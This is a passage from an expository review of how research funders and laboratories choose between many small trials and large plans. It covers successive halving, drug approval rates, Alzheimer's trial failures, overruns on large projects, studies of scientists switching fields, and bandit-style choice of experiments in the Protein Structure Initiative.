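Combining parallel and sequential trials can be better still. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of trials when each has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run at once, the best number is 108, with a 66% chance of success. If the developer can split them into two rounds and skip the second after an early success, the best plan allows up to 174 trials, with an 83% chance of success. Two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, but a third or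 fourth added little.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) is an earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to the memorandum, the case for parallel work is clearest when the developer wants a large technical advance, does not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. The wartime atomic bomb programme used parallel approaches. In the aircraft example, every design works eventually and the developer is uncertain only about the cost and the delay, whereas a long shot may never work.

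### Successive halving

Nelson's developer chooses one design from several prototypes in a single step. Machine-learning researchers use a procedure with several rounds, called *successive halving*, to choose settings for their models. They test every candidate briefly, keep the better half, double the testing time for each remaining candidate, and repeat until one is left.

Under successive halving, a laboratory with eight candidates could give each one month of work, then give the best four two more months each, and the best two four more months each. Each round takes eight months of work, for a total of 24. The two finalists get seven months each, compared with three months per candidate if the same budget were split equally.

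The table shows invented scores for eight candidates, including the scores that the dropped ones would have reached with more work.

| Candidate | Score after 1 month | After 3 months | After 7 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 15 | Dropped in round 2 |
| B | 11 | 20 | 30 | Wins |
| C | 10 | 17 | 24 | Loses in round 3 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 14 | Dropped in round 2 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 12 | Dropped in round 1 |
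| F | 6 | 8 | 9 | Dropped in round 1 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 5 | Dropped in round 1 |
| H | 2 | 15 | 60 | Dropped in round 1 |

The procedure works well for A, which leads after a month but improves slowly, because the second round shows how slowly it improves. H would have been twice as good as the winner, but it starts in last place and is eliminated in the first round. Later rounds can correct an early score that was too high, but they can't bring back an eliminated candidate, so the first round should eliminate fewer candidates.

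With a longer first round of three months per candidate, H would rank third and reach the next round, where it would win after four more months. That schedule needs 40 months of work instead of 24. A laboratory that cannot do that much work could reserve part of its budget for long trials of a few candidates, chosen without regard to their early scores.

Bad luck can also eliminate a good candidate. If the best one has an 80% chance of surviving each of three cuts, it has only a 51% chance of surviving them all.

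### Plans that small trials cannot judge

Successive halving works only if early scores help predict later ones. Suppose that each of the eight candidates, like the telescope described earlier, yields nothing until it is complete. All the early scores are then zero, so the laboratory can only choose survivors at random, and the best candidate has a one-in-eight chance of winning. Picking one plan at random at the start would give the best candidate the same chance and leave all 24 months for the chosen plan, whereas successive halving gives the winner only seven. If a plan takes two years to complete, the laboratory can finish one only by committing to it from the start.

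Small trials can also mislead when they do produce results, because a small version of a technology may behave differently from the full-size one. For example, a chemical reaction that is safe in a flask can overheat in a factory tank, because a larger volume loses heat more slowly. This problem doesn't arise in Azevedo and colleagues' model, where a test measures the same thing that the company gets after adopting the idea, so adding users brings the estimate ever closer to the truth.

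Suppose the random error in a small trial is typically 1 unit, and the gap between small-scale and full-scale performance is typically 3 units. The combined error is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. Averaging a hundred such trials cuts the random error to 0.1, but the combined error falls only to about 3.0. To reduce it further, the laboratory must run a trial closer to full size, which may cost nearly as much as the large plan.

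## Counted success rates for long shots and for large projects

A laboratory needs a realistic estimate of its chance of success to use any of these models, and few fields count their failures well enough to provide one. Drug development comes closest. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. US law has required companies to register most of these trials since 2007, so there is usually a record when a drug fails.

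### Drug candidates from first human trial to approval

A drug entering Phase I has about a 6.7% chance of approval, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* The figure comes from Biomedtracker, a commercial database, and is based on 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times. The rate was 7.9% in the same series three years earlier, and 9.6% in an older edition from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association.

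Part of the fall may reflect better use of early trials. More than 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–2008, and fewer than 40% do now. Companies increasingly test drugs on patients at that stage, not just on healthy volunteers, and drop those that seem to do little. If failures had only moved earlier, the pass rates for Phases II and III should have risen, but they have also declined. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, at 28%.

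Studies of drug success rates usually multiply the recent pass rates of each trial phase instead of following each drug from start to finish. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) consider this a source of bias in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. They compared the number of drugs that leading companies put into Phase I with the number that won US approval between 2006 and 2022.

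Success rates differ widely between diseases. In Vivo gives 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, a separate count for 2000–2018, gives similar rates for blood disorders (17.8%) and cancer (4.1%) but 8.6% for respiratory disease. The low rate for cancer is therefore better established than the low rate for respiratory disease.

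In the same count, a successful cancer drug costs about $85 million to develop, or about $596 million including the candidates that fail. At a 4.1% success rate, developers try about 24 candidates for each approval, but including the failures raises the cost only sevenfold, presumably because developers drop most bad candidates before the expensive trials.

Unfinished projects can make a success rate almost meaningless. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed drugs from 261 American trials that began between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 27 drugs and companies had withdrawn seven. The other 227 were still in development or had an unknown status. Approved drugs therefore made up 10% of the total, or 79% of those with a known outcome, and the true chance of success could be far from both figures.

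Approval is also a generous definition of success. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* covers 190 drugs that regulators approved between 2004 and 2011. About half never appeared in a ranking of the top 3,000 medicines, though some of those treat rare diseases and may still be valuable.

### Alzheimer's disease

*Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014) reports 413 trials of 244 compounds in the US trial register for 2002–2012. Only one compound, memantine, reached the market, which gives the widely quoted failure rate of 99.6%. Memantine treats symptoms and does not slow the disease.

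The 0.4% success rate is probably too low, because many of the 244 Alzheimer's compounds were still in early trials when the count ended. Among compounds that had finished Phase III, one in 54 succeeded, or 1.8%. A later review, cited in *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, counted 98 failed compounds and two successes in Phase II and III trials registered from 2004 onwards, a success rate of 2%, compared with an average of 17.8% across all areas of medicine.

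### Drug targets with genetic support

Most drugs act on a particular protein, the drug's target, and a gene carries the instructions for making that protein. If people with an unusual version of the gene are more or less likely to get a disease, the protein probably plays a part in it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) asked whether such genetic evidence predicts which drugs succeed.

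One study examined 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. A pair had genetic support if studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Of the 13,022 pairs that had reached Phase I, those with support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a marketed drug as those without it. The advantage came mainly in Phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works. The ratio was 3.7 for genes behind inherited disorders that a single gene can cause, where there is little doubt about which gene matters.

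If a target without support has a 6% chance, one with support would have about 15.6%. A company would then need about four independent programmes, instead of eleven, for an even chance of at least one approval.

Companies mostly didn't know about the genetic evidence when they chose these targets, because geneticists found it later. This makes it less likely that the supported programmes succeeded because companies spent more on them. But the figure therefore describes past programmes that happened to have genetic support. Nobody knows how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose its targets, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out about earlier versions of this research.

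The size of the advantage also depends on which trials are counted. *ct-validation* (2026) reproduced the figure of 2.6 with the original trial data, and newer genetic evidence barely changed it. The figure fell to about 1.6 with trial data combined from several public sources, and rose to 2.9 with data from a single curated public source. The direction of the effect looks secure, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

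The odds can be very poor at the start of a process even when a later filter works well. Two large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of genes linked to the disease from 217 to 862. One of the first 217 genes (0.46%) and two of the 645 new ones (0.31%) were targets of marketed drugs and had no stronger evidence behind them. Among 19 genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes or related conditions, four (21%) were targets of marketed drugs.

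### More candidates or better-chosen ones

Drug companies can try to win more approvals by starting with more candidates or by choosing them better. At the rates above, a company would expect six approvals from 100 candidates without genetic support, or from 39 candidates with genetic support.

Rising costs have strengthened the case for choosing drug candidates better. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Changes in the failure rate of human trials explain little of this decline. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of 25 publications, traced that rate back to 1963, and its sequel, *Six decades of evidence*, found that it stayed between about 80% and 91%. A fall in the success rate from 20% to 9% would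 only roughly double the number of candidates needed per approval. Most of the remaining decline must come from higher spending on each candidate, which has made it very expensive to get an extra drug by starting more candidates.

Some companies report large gains from better selection. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer's Phase II success rate rose from 19% to 53% after it began using *biomarkers*, measurable signs in the body that a drug is reaching its target and having an effect. But this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and Pfizer may have changed the kinds of drugs it tested at the same time.

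In Vivo raises the main objection to chasing a high success rate. A company can reach one by copying drugs that already work, and will then avoid diseases such as Alzheimer's where the need is greatest. *Six decades of evidence* answers a critic who explained the steady failure rate partly as an economic equilibrium, in which a company with better methods could attempt harder problems and might fail as often as before. From its own data, the review attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology, but this doesn't rule out the economic explanation, because a company that attempts harder problems will have more biological failures.

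Early figures on AI in drug discovery are compatible with both sides. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies that used AI with similar companies that did not. Programmes that used AI passed Phase I 75% of the time, substantially more often than the others, but did no better in Phase II. Most had used AI to design a molecule for a known target. A better molecule would be more likely to pass safety tests, but it would not make the theory behind the target any more likely to be right. The sample was small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

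### From promising discovery to treatment

Counts that begin with Phase I leave out everything that failed earlier. To start from an earlier stage, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading science journals from 1979 to 1983 for articles that clearly promised a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease. They found 101, then checked what had become of each by October 2002.

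Of the 101 discoveries, 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, 19 to a trial with a favourable result, and five to a licensed treatment. Doctors used only one of those treatments widely. The rate is therefore 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on the definition of success. All 101 had already succeeded in the laboratory and been accepted by a major journal, so the rate for ordinary ideas in the same fields was presumably lower.

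Discoveries that had not led to a human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. Those with an author from industry moved to human trials about eight times as fast as others. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that were already closest to use.

Two reviews of treatments tested on animals found similar success rates. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* reviewed 281 treatments at least ten years after each was first studied in animals. Half had reached some human study and 5% had won approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 83 drugs for acute injuries that had been tested in rodents and then in people, and classed 3 (3.6%) as clear successes. Another 29 were approved for a different condition,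 and some of those, such as statins, were already familiar medicines. Counting approvals for any condition would raise the rate more than tenfold.

### Exploratory grants, research agencies and start-ups

From 1990 to 2006, staff at the US National Science Foundation could award small grants for untested ideas without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, studied the 4,972 grants, which averaged less than $60,000. They concluded that more than 10% had led to transformative results, such as a new method of reading DNA by passing it through tiny pores. Their benchmark was about 3%, the share of research projects that the US National Academies had suggested would lead to such results.

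This is an unusually high rate for long shots, but the evidence for it is weak. The evaluators surveyed the researchers and interviewed the foundation's staff, then used citations and other records to check some of the projects these people had described as important. They had no comparison group. At the outset they had expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones, so whether the programme beat expectations depends on whether its successes count as significant or spectacular.

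Many of the grants may not have been long shots. Researchers usually discussed an idea with the foundation's staff before applying, and 76% of applications succeeded in 2005. Only about a quarter of the surveyed researchers said they had chosen this route largely because reviewers might find the idea too risky, new or controversial. Wagner and Alexander took the high success rate as a sign that staff had been too cautious.

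The grants look more successful when judged as cheap first trials. Two thirds of the researchers had used their results for a full-sized grant proposal, or planned to. Of those known to have applied, 73% had won a grant by the time of the survey and 9% were still waiting for a decision. Some researchers also reported that their project had shown an idea to be unworkable, which counts as a failure if only transformative results count as successes.

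NIH (2021), in an evaluation of its own awards for high-risk research, suggested that transformative results can take a decade or more to recognise. A count made soon after a project ends will therefore miss some slow successes and may include exciting results that later come to nothing.

The agencies most famous for backing long shots are harder to assess. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, paid for the computer network from which the internet grew, but a list of such successes doesn't give a success rate without a count of comparable projects that produced nothing. The same problem applies to lists of the best companies funded by ARPA-E, a younger agency on the same model that funds energy technology. David Lang, who runs a programme of small science grants, reports that an experienced funder at an agency of this type found no correlation between grant size and project success.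 If that held generally, it would favour many small grants, but it is one person's recollection. Funders also choose the size of each grant to suit the project, which could hide a real benefit of extra money.

Venture-backed companies leave better records, but those records measure financial success, such as the stock-market listings and high-value sales that Yin and colleagues counted. A company can achieve either with an ordinary product and good timing, or it can solve a hard technical problem and still fail for lack of customers. Investors also avoid many of the hardest problems. Cohen (2026) says the American government's seed funds for small businesses serve work that is "too uncertain or long horizon for much private capital". A success rate for venture-backed companies would leave out much of that work, so it would be of little use for estimating a laboratory's chances of finding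 a new material.

### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg has the largest collection of data on big projects. It covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* The projects include dams, roads, Olympic Games, computer systems and power stations. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

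The benefits are measures such as how many passengers a railway carries or how many people attend a conference centre, as Gardner explains in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). The 0.5% includes only projects that met all three promises, so a railway that carries every expected passenger but opens a year late is excluded. The three figures don't measure how many projects delivered their benefits late or over budget, which is what someone with an unsolved problem would most like to know.

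Going over budget is different from failing to solve the problem. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, and astronomers now use it to observe some of the earliest galaxies. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than planned and took almost three times as long, but it was finished and hosts performances. A drug trial can also pass Flyvbjerg's first two tests, by finishing on budget and on time, and still find that the drug does nothing.

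Whether a project finishes on budget also depends on the forecast. If planners had asked for twice as much money at the start, more projects would have finished on budget without working any better. Long shots often have no serious forecast to compare results against.

Overruns still matter to a laboratory making this choice, because they use up money that could have paid for other approaches. Flyvbjerg and Gardner cite Scotland's parliament building, which went 978% over budget, and warn that most kinds of project have fat tails, meaning that extreme overruns are more common than a normal distribution would predict. A laboratory that commits five years of funding to a plan that turns out to need ten may have to stop before it has any results.

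Large projects that go well often contain many small trials. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe how the architect Frank Gehry tests a building in wooden and digital models before construction, and how Pixar repeatedly shows rough versions of a film to an audience and revises them. In *‘What’s my Lego?’* they also recommend building large things from small repeated units. These methods work best when a model or a single unit behaves like the finished project.

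### Comparing the rates

| What was counted | Number | Meaning of success | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug programmes from Phase I, 2014–2023 | 10,954 | Approval | 6.7% | In Vivo |
| Alzheimer's compounds, 2002–2012 | 244 | Approval | 0.4% | Cummings and colleagues |
| Treatments tested on animals | 281 | Approval | 5% | *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* |
| Highly promising discoveries, 1979–1983 | 101 | Licensed treatment | 5% | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
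| The same discoveries | 101 | Widely used treatment | 1% | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
| Small exploratory grants, 1990–2006 | 4,972 | Transformative result, as judged by evaluators | Over 10% | Wagner and Alexander |
| Large projects | Over 16,000 | On budget | 48% | Flyvbjerg and Gardner |
| Large projects | Over 16,000 | On budget and on time | 8.5% | Flyvbjerg and Gardner |
| Large projects | Over 16,000 | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% | Flyvbjerg and Gardner |

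These success rates use different standards, so they don't show that exploratory grants are twenty times as successful as large projects. A grant counted as a success if it produced something that people later judged important, while a large project had to meet three separate promised targets. Drug candidates and dams also carry different risks, since engineers already know that dams can work.

Drug programmes can also be counted on either side of the comparison, so the 6.7% rate describes both many small trials and many large plans. A candidate that is one small trial among thousands for the industry takes many years and most of a young company's money if it is that company's only drug.

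Comparisons within one set of records are much safer. It is fair to compare success rates for cancer and blood disorders in the same database, for drugs with and without genetic support, or for Alzheimer's drugs and the average for the same phases. A fair comparison of many small trials with one large plan would need groups that worked on the same problem, had similar budgets and faced the same test of success, and none of these counts includes such groups.

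### When a field has no successes to count

By 2014, Alzheimer's researchers had registered 221 trials of drugs meant to slow the disease. Cummings and colleagues found none that had worked, though a few were still running. The only base rate available to someone entering the field then was zero, which can't be taken literally because every solved problem once had the same record.

An unbroken run of failures can be used to estimate how high the success rate could plausibly be. If n independent tries each succeed with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n when n is large. For 221 trials, the limit is about 1.4%. For ten trials, the exact formula gives about 26%, so ten straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of one in four.

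A newcomer can also start from the rate in a neighbouring field. The 6.7% rate for all drugs is the same as one success in 15 attempts. If the newcomer counts those 15 attempts as if they had happened in the new field and then fails ten times, the estimated success rate is one in 25, or 4%. After 50 failures in total, it is one in 65, or 1.5%. The choice of 15 is a judgement about how similar the fields are. Someone who thinks they are very similar could start from two successes in 30, which would make the estimate fall more slowly.

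Both calculations assume independent failures, but the Alzheimer's trials were not independent. Cummings and colleagues classified 146 compounds meant to slow the disease, and 70 of them targeted amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains. If such overlap made the 221 trials equivalent to only ten independent ones, the upper limit on the success rate would be 26%, not 1.4%. It therefore helps a newcomer to count distinct ideas as well as trials.

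Regulators then approved two amyloid drugs, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, after they slowed decline by 27% and 29% in trials, according to BioSpace's *Biogen, AriBio lead the way in slowing cognitive decline in Alzheimer’s* (2026). One explanation is that the earlier drugs removed too little amyloid to test the idea well. A Roche executive told Fierce Biotech, in *Roche ‘very interested’ in testing tau for Alzheimer’s*, that a drug must remove a substantial amount of amyloid before patients benefit. Roche abandoned two amyloid antibodies in 2022 and is now testing a third that removes the protein faster, with results due in 2028.

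Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, questions whether the field has had a success, doubting that the two drugs' benefit is large enough to matter to patients. Guth also blames institutions for staying with amyloid too long, but Guth's own count weakens the case that switching targets would have been enough. Of 497 trials between 2010 and 2026, 31% targeted amyloid, and the varied alternatives failed almost as consistently. Guth suspects a shared cause, such as treating patients years after the damage began.

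The newest Alzheimer's results are mixed. In 2026 AriBio reported that its drug AR1001, which doesn't target amyloid, had slowed decline by 31% among 604 patients who took it alone, but the drug had no statistically significant effect across all 1,535 patients in the trial. Researchers have meanwhile tried a wider range of approaches, and amyloid drugs now make up 18% of those in development, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

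A field with no final successes may still have intermediate ones to count. Of the 101 promising discoveries, 27% reached a randomised trial, 70% of those had a favourable trial, and 26% of the favourable ones led to a licence. Multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate of 5%. A newcomer who could find only the first two rates could multiply them to get 19%, an upper limit on the chance of success, but would have to estimate the last rate from another field.

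## Records of researchers and laboratories that switched or persisted

Success rates for drugs and large projects describe attempts rather than the people who made them. Millions of papers, patents and grant applications carry names and dates, so analysts can use them to compare scientists who changed direction with those who stayed. But the scientists usually chose whether to switch, so those who switched may already have differed from those who stayed.

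### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each new paper or patent was from its authors' earlier work, across 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million US patents. Nature published the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, as *The pivot penalty in research*.

For papers, Hill and colleagues measured how far a scientist had pivoted by comparing the mix of journals cited in a new paper with the mix the same scientist had cited before. The pivot score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two mixes, a standard measure of overlap. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one that cites only journals new to the scientist scores 1. If a chemist has always divided her citations equally between two journals, and her next paper divides them equally between one of those and a new journal, that paper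 scores 0.5. For patents, the score uses technology classes instead of journals.

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If each paper were an independent try, a scientist who wrote ten papers with the smallest pivots would have a 54% chance of at least one high-impact paper, while ten with the largest pivots would give a 20% chance. Patents show a similar decline as pivots get larger.

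Weaker scientists might pivot more often, which would produce a gap even if pivoting did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, a researcher's low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to be high-impact and the high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage points, as seems probable, the gap shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.9, so fixed differences between people explain about a quarter of the original gap. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

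### Retractions and COVID-19

Comparing papers by the same scientist does not control for timing. A scientist may pivot because the old project has stalled or a grant has ended, and the next paper might have done badly even without the pivot. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that pushed scientists out of an area or pulled them into one.

When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists who have built on it may have to change topics through no fault of their own. Hill and colleagues compared such scientists with similar ones who had not built on a retracted paper. Those affected by a retraction moved further from their earlier work, and the impact of their papers fell. Because the retraction was not their doing, a decline in their own performance is less likely to have caused both changes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pivot, however, because a retraction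 can also ruin results that a scientist already has in progress.

Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The papers were too recent for a long citation count, so the researchers judged each one by the usual share of high-impact papers in its journal. COVID-19 papers did better than average, but the further scientists had moved from their earlier work to write them, the less well the papers did. The decline with distance appeared for large and small teams, and for work with and without grants.

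### What the measure leaves out

Citations are a rough measure of a paper's value. They show whether other scientists used or noticed it. A much-cited COVID-19 paper could still report a drug trial too small to be conclusive. Citations may also arrive late for people who cross between fields. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise a review of the working paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The only reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result.

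The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. A scientist who starts reading a different set of chemistry journals gets a higher pivot score without leaving chemistry. But biologists and physicists both cite general journals such as Nature and Science, so a move between the two subjects can look smaller than it is.

The review also raises the concern that the benefits of pivoting are under-explored, which matters most for a comparison of strategies. The score applies to one paper at a time, but a move to a new area can take years to produce results. Suppose a scientist has written ten papers in one area and then moves to another, where she cites entirely different journals. If the comparison covers all her earlier papers, and each has the same number of references, her first paper in the new area scores 1. The second scores 0.90, the sixth 0.55 and the eleventh 0.29.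 If the eleventh is her breakthrough, the analysis records a success for a fairly small pivot, although she would not have written the paper without the large one.

The figures also don't show what the scientist would have achieved by staying, so the penalty can't establish that switching was the worse choice. After a retraction, staying may mean building on a false result, and the fair comparison is then between a difficult start in a new area and more work in an unproductive one.

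### When the old area loses its value

In machine learning, sticking with earlier research topics became a disadvantage. In 2012 a program called AlexNet drew wide attention by recognising images far more accurately than its rivals, and the field turned from older statistical methods to deep neural networks. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet, and measured persistence by how much each scientist's new work overlapped with the old.

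Scientists who persisted with their earlier work published more throughout than those who moved, but after the change their papers had less impact. Impact per author kept rising as the overlap with earlier work fell. Scientists who had been successful before 2012, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Most of the field moved only a moderate distance from earlier work. Bao and colleagues suggest that larger moves brought more citations but fewer papers, and that institutions put scientists who made them at a disadvantage.

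This is the opposite of the pivot penalty. Bao and colleagues concluded that neither the popularity of deep learning nor the departure of unsuccessful scientists explained the pattern. But a machine-learning researcher in 2011 would have had to guess whether deep learning would last, whereas Bao and colleagues chose to study it because it had succeeded. Survivorship bias could therefore exaggerate the return on following a new trend.

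Politics can also devalue a line of work. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examined American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. Those who stayed close to their earlier topics lost more funding afterwards, while those who switched showed no significant loss of American funding. The scientists who switched may have had more options from the start, and funding doesn't measure the quality of their new work.

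### Switching at different points in a career

A newcomer to a field lacks the knowledge, contacts and reputation of established researchers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for switching even among applicants for doctoral places, who have had little time to build any of these in their old field. A recommendation from someone who had published in the target discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Part of the difficulty may therefore be persuading insiders, although applicants with such a letter could also be better prepared. Pivoters who won a place were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work, which is evidence against the idea that early pivots lower average results but raise the chance of a breakthrough.

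Switching topics may do less harm later in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched less than average during roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more than average afterwards. Early switching may reduce productivity, or young scientists may switch because their first topic is too difficult to yield any papers. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that when a researcher became more specialised by one standard deviation, citations per paper rose by about 25%. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers, but specialising never hurt them at the career stages in the data.

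One argument for tenure is that permanent jobs let American academics pursue risky ideas, much as long grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are meant to let biologists change course. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 faculty members for five years before and five years after their tenure decisions. About two thirds took up at least one new topic after tenure and about a third dropped an old one, but almost all continued some of their earlier work. Because they pivoted by adding topics, they had existing work to fall back on if the new work failed.

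The researchers' work became more novel after tenure, and a smaller share of it reached the top 5% by citations. This is weak evidence that exploration reduces the share of highly cited papers, because tenure also ended the pressure to impress a committee. A scientist who had worked as hard as possible on the safest route to a much-cited paper might produce fewer afterwards, even without changing topic.

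Switching topics could look harmful if success is measured by citations, but useful if the aim is to find new directions. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, includes a study by Yang of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Yang found that an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive. Another study in the inventory found that highly disruptive papers increasingly receive few citations. However, a newcomer who cites unusual sources might score as disruptive simply because nobody else in the field cites those sources.

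### Learning from repeated failure

People can also change direction within one project. A scientist whose grant application fails can start again from nothing, or keep the good parts and rewrite the rest. Yin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice.

In the model, every attempt has many independent parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. Each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. For each part, the person looks back over the last k attempts and finds the best version. Reusing it takes no time. Writing a new version takes one unit of time and produces a random score, which may be better or worse. If the best earlier version scores x, the person writes a new one with probability

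(1 − x)^α

where a higher α means that they are more willing to leave good parts alone.

Suppose α is 0.6. The person then rewrites a part that scores 0.9 about a quarter of the time. If they look back only one attempt, a single bad rewrite loses the good version for ever, and it survives for about four attempts on average. If they look back two attempts, they lose it only after two bad rewrites in a row, and it survives for about 20. (Both figures ignore the one rewrite in ten that scores even higher.)

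This difference produces a threshold at k = 1/α, or about 1.67 in the example. Below the threshold, quality improves slightly over the first few attempts and then stalls, because the person loses good parts as fast as they find them. Above it, quality keeps rising and each attempt takes less time than the last. Two otherwise identical people can therefore start with equal scores and end up with very different ones if one considers only the last attempt and the other considers the last two. Considering more attempts soon stops helping, though. With α at 0.6, someone who considers the last three attempts improves at the same long-run rate as someone who considers them all.

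Yin and colleagues tested the model's predictions about scores and dates because they could not observe what anyone remembered or reused. Their records covered 776,721 grant applications from 139,091 investigators, and 58,111 start-ups. Investigators and founders who eventually succeeded began no better than those who gave up after about as many failures. By the second attempt, only those who eventually succeeded had improved. The evidence for this early improvement is weak for grants (p = 0.09) and somewhat stronger for start-ups (p = 0.04), where the measure of quality is how much investors put in.

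The intervals between failures distinguished the two groups more clearly. Eventual winners reapplied sooner after each successive failure, while the others showed no such trend, and the groups already differed at the second interval. Given only the dates of the first three failures for one eventual winner and one applicant who never won a grant, a simple statistical model could pick out the winner nearly 70% of the time.

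Speed might have causes other than a good memory. An applicant with encouraging reviewers or more staff could also return sooner with a better proposal. Yin and colleagues considered whether the unsuccessful group had put its effort into other activities, but thought this unlikely because the same pattern appeared in such different occupations. They also got similar results after excluding revisions of earlier grant applications.

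The unsuccessful people in the model do not work less than the others, but they rewrite more, including parts that were already good. This favours pivots that keep the data, tools and methods that worked over pivots that discard everything. But in the model every part can improve, and better parts always make a better attempt, so it cannot represent a fundamentally flawed approach. A scientist who followed it could spend years writing better applications more quickly for an idea that cannot work.

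### Nearly a million trials on protein structures

Few laboratories record their failed experiments in enough detail to show how they choose the next one, but those in the Protein Structure Initiative had to. The US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion on this programme between 2000 and 2015 to find the three-dimensional shapes of protein molecules. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo used the programme's public records of 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins.

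About 98% of the trials failed. Each had several steps, and failure at any step meant starting again. A trial that nearly succeeded did little to help the next one on the same protein, which could still fail at the first step. But the trials were small. Four large laboratories ran 85% of them, and their funding averaged about $880 per trial and $119,000 per structure solved.

From 2005 these four laboratories gave many proteins one trial each and then returned to those that seemed important or promising. They had software that predicted which proteins would be easiest, but no formal rule for choosing among them. Zhuo tested ten possible rules to see which best reproduced their daily choices. The closest match gives each protein a score with three components:

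- the expected value of another trial, which depends on the chance of success and on how much the laboratory wants that structure
- a bonus for proteins with few trials so far
- a deduction that grows with the time since the last trial

The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the fourth trial on a protein earns half the bonus of the first, and the sixteenth earns a quarter. This is close to upper confidence bound, a standard bandit rule that favours options whose value is still uncertain. Zhuo's rule gave an average probability of 73–87% to the trials that the laboratories ran, and less than 1% to those they did not run, in years not used to fit it. The laboratories let some proteins slip down the list but never formally abandoned any, and occasionally came back to one years later.

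Zhuo then simulated what would have happened under other rules. Under a greedy rule, a laboratory always chose the protein with the highest expected value. Under another, called explore-then-commit, it tried every new protein once and then followed the greedy rule, so despite the name it could still switch proteins every day. The last two columns show how much more or less valuable the results would have been than under the rule the laboratories seem to have followed.

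| Laboratory | Trials per protein | Proteins solved | Greedy rule | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 9.3 | 3.7% | +25% | +28% |
| Illinois | 2.1 | 2.9% | −71% | −43% |
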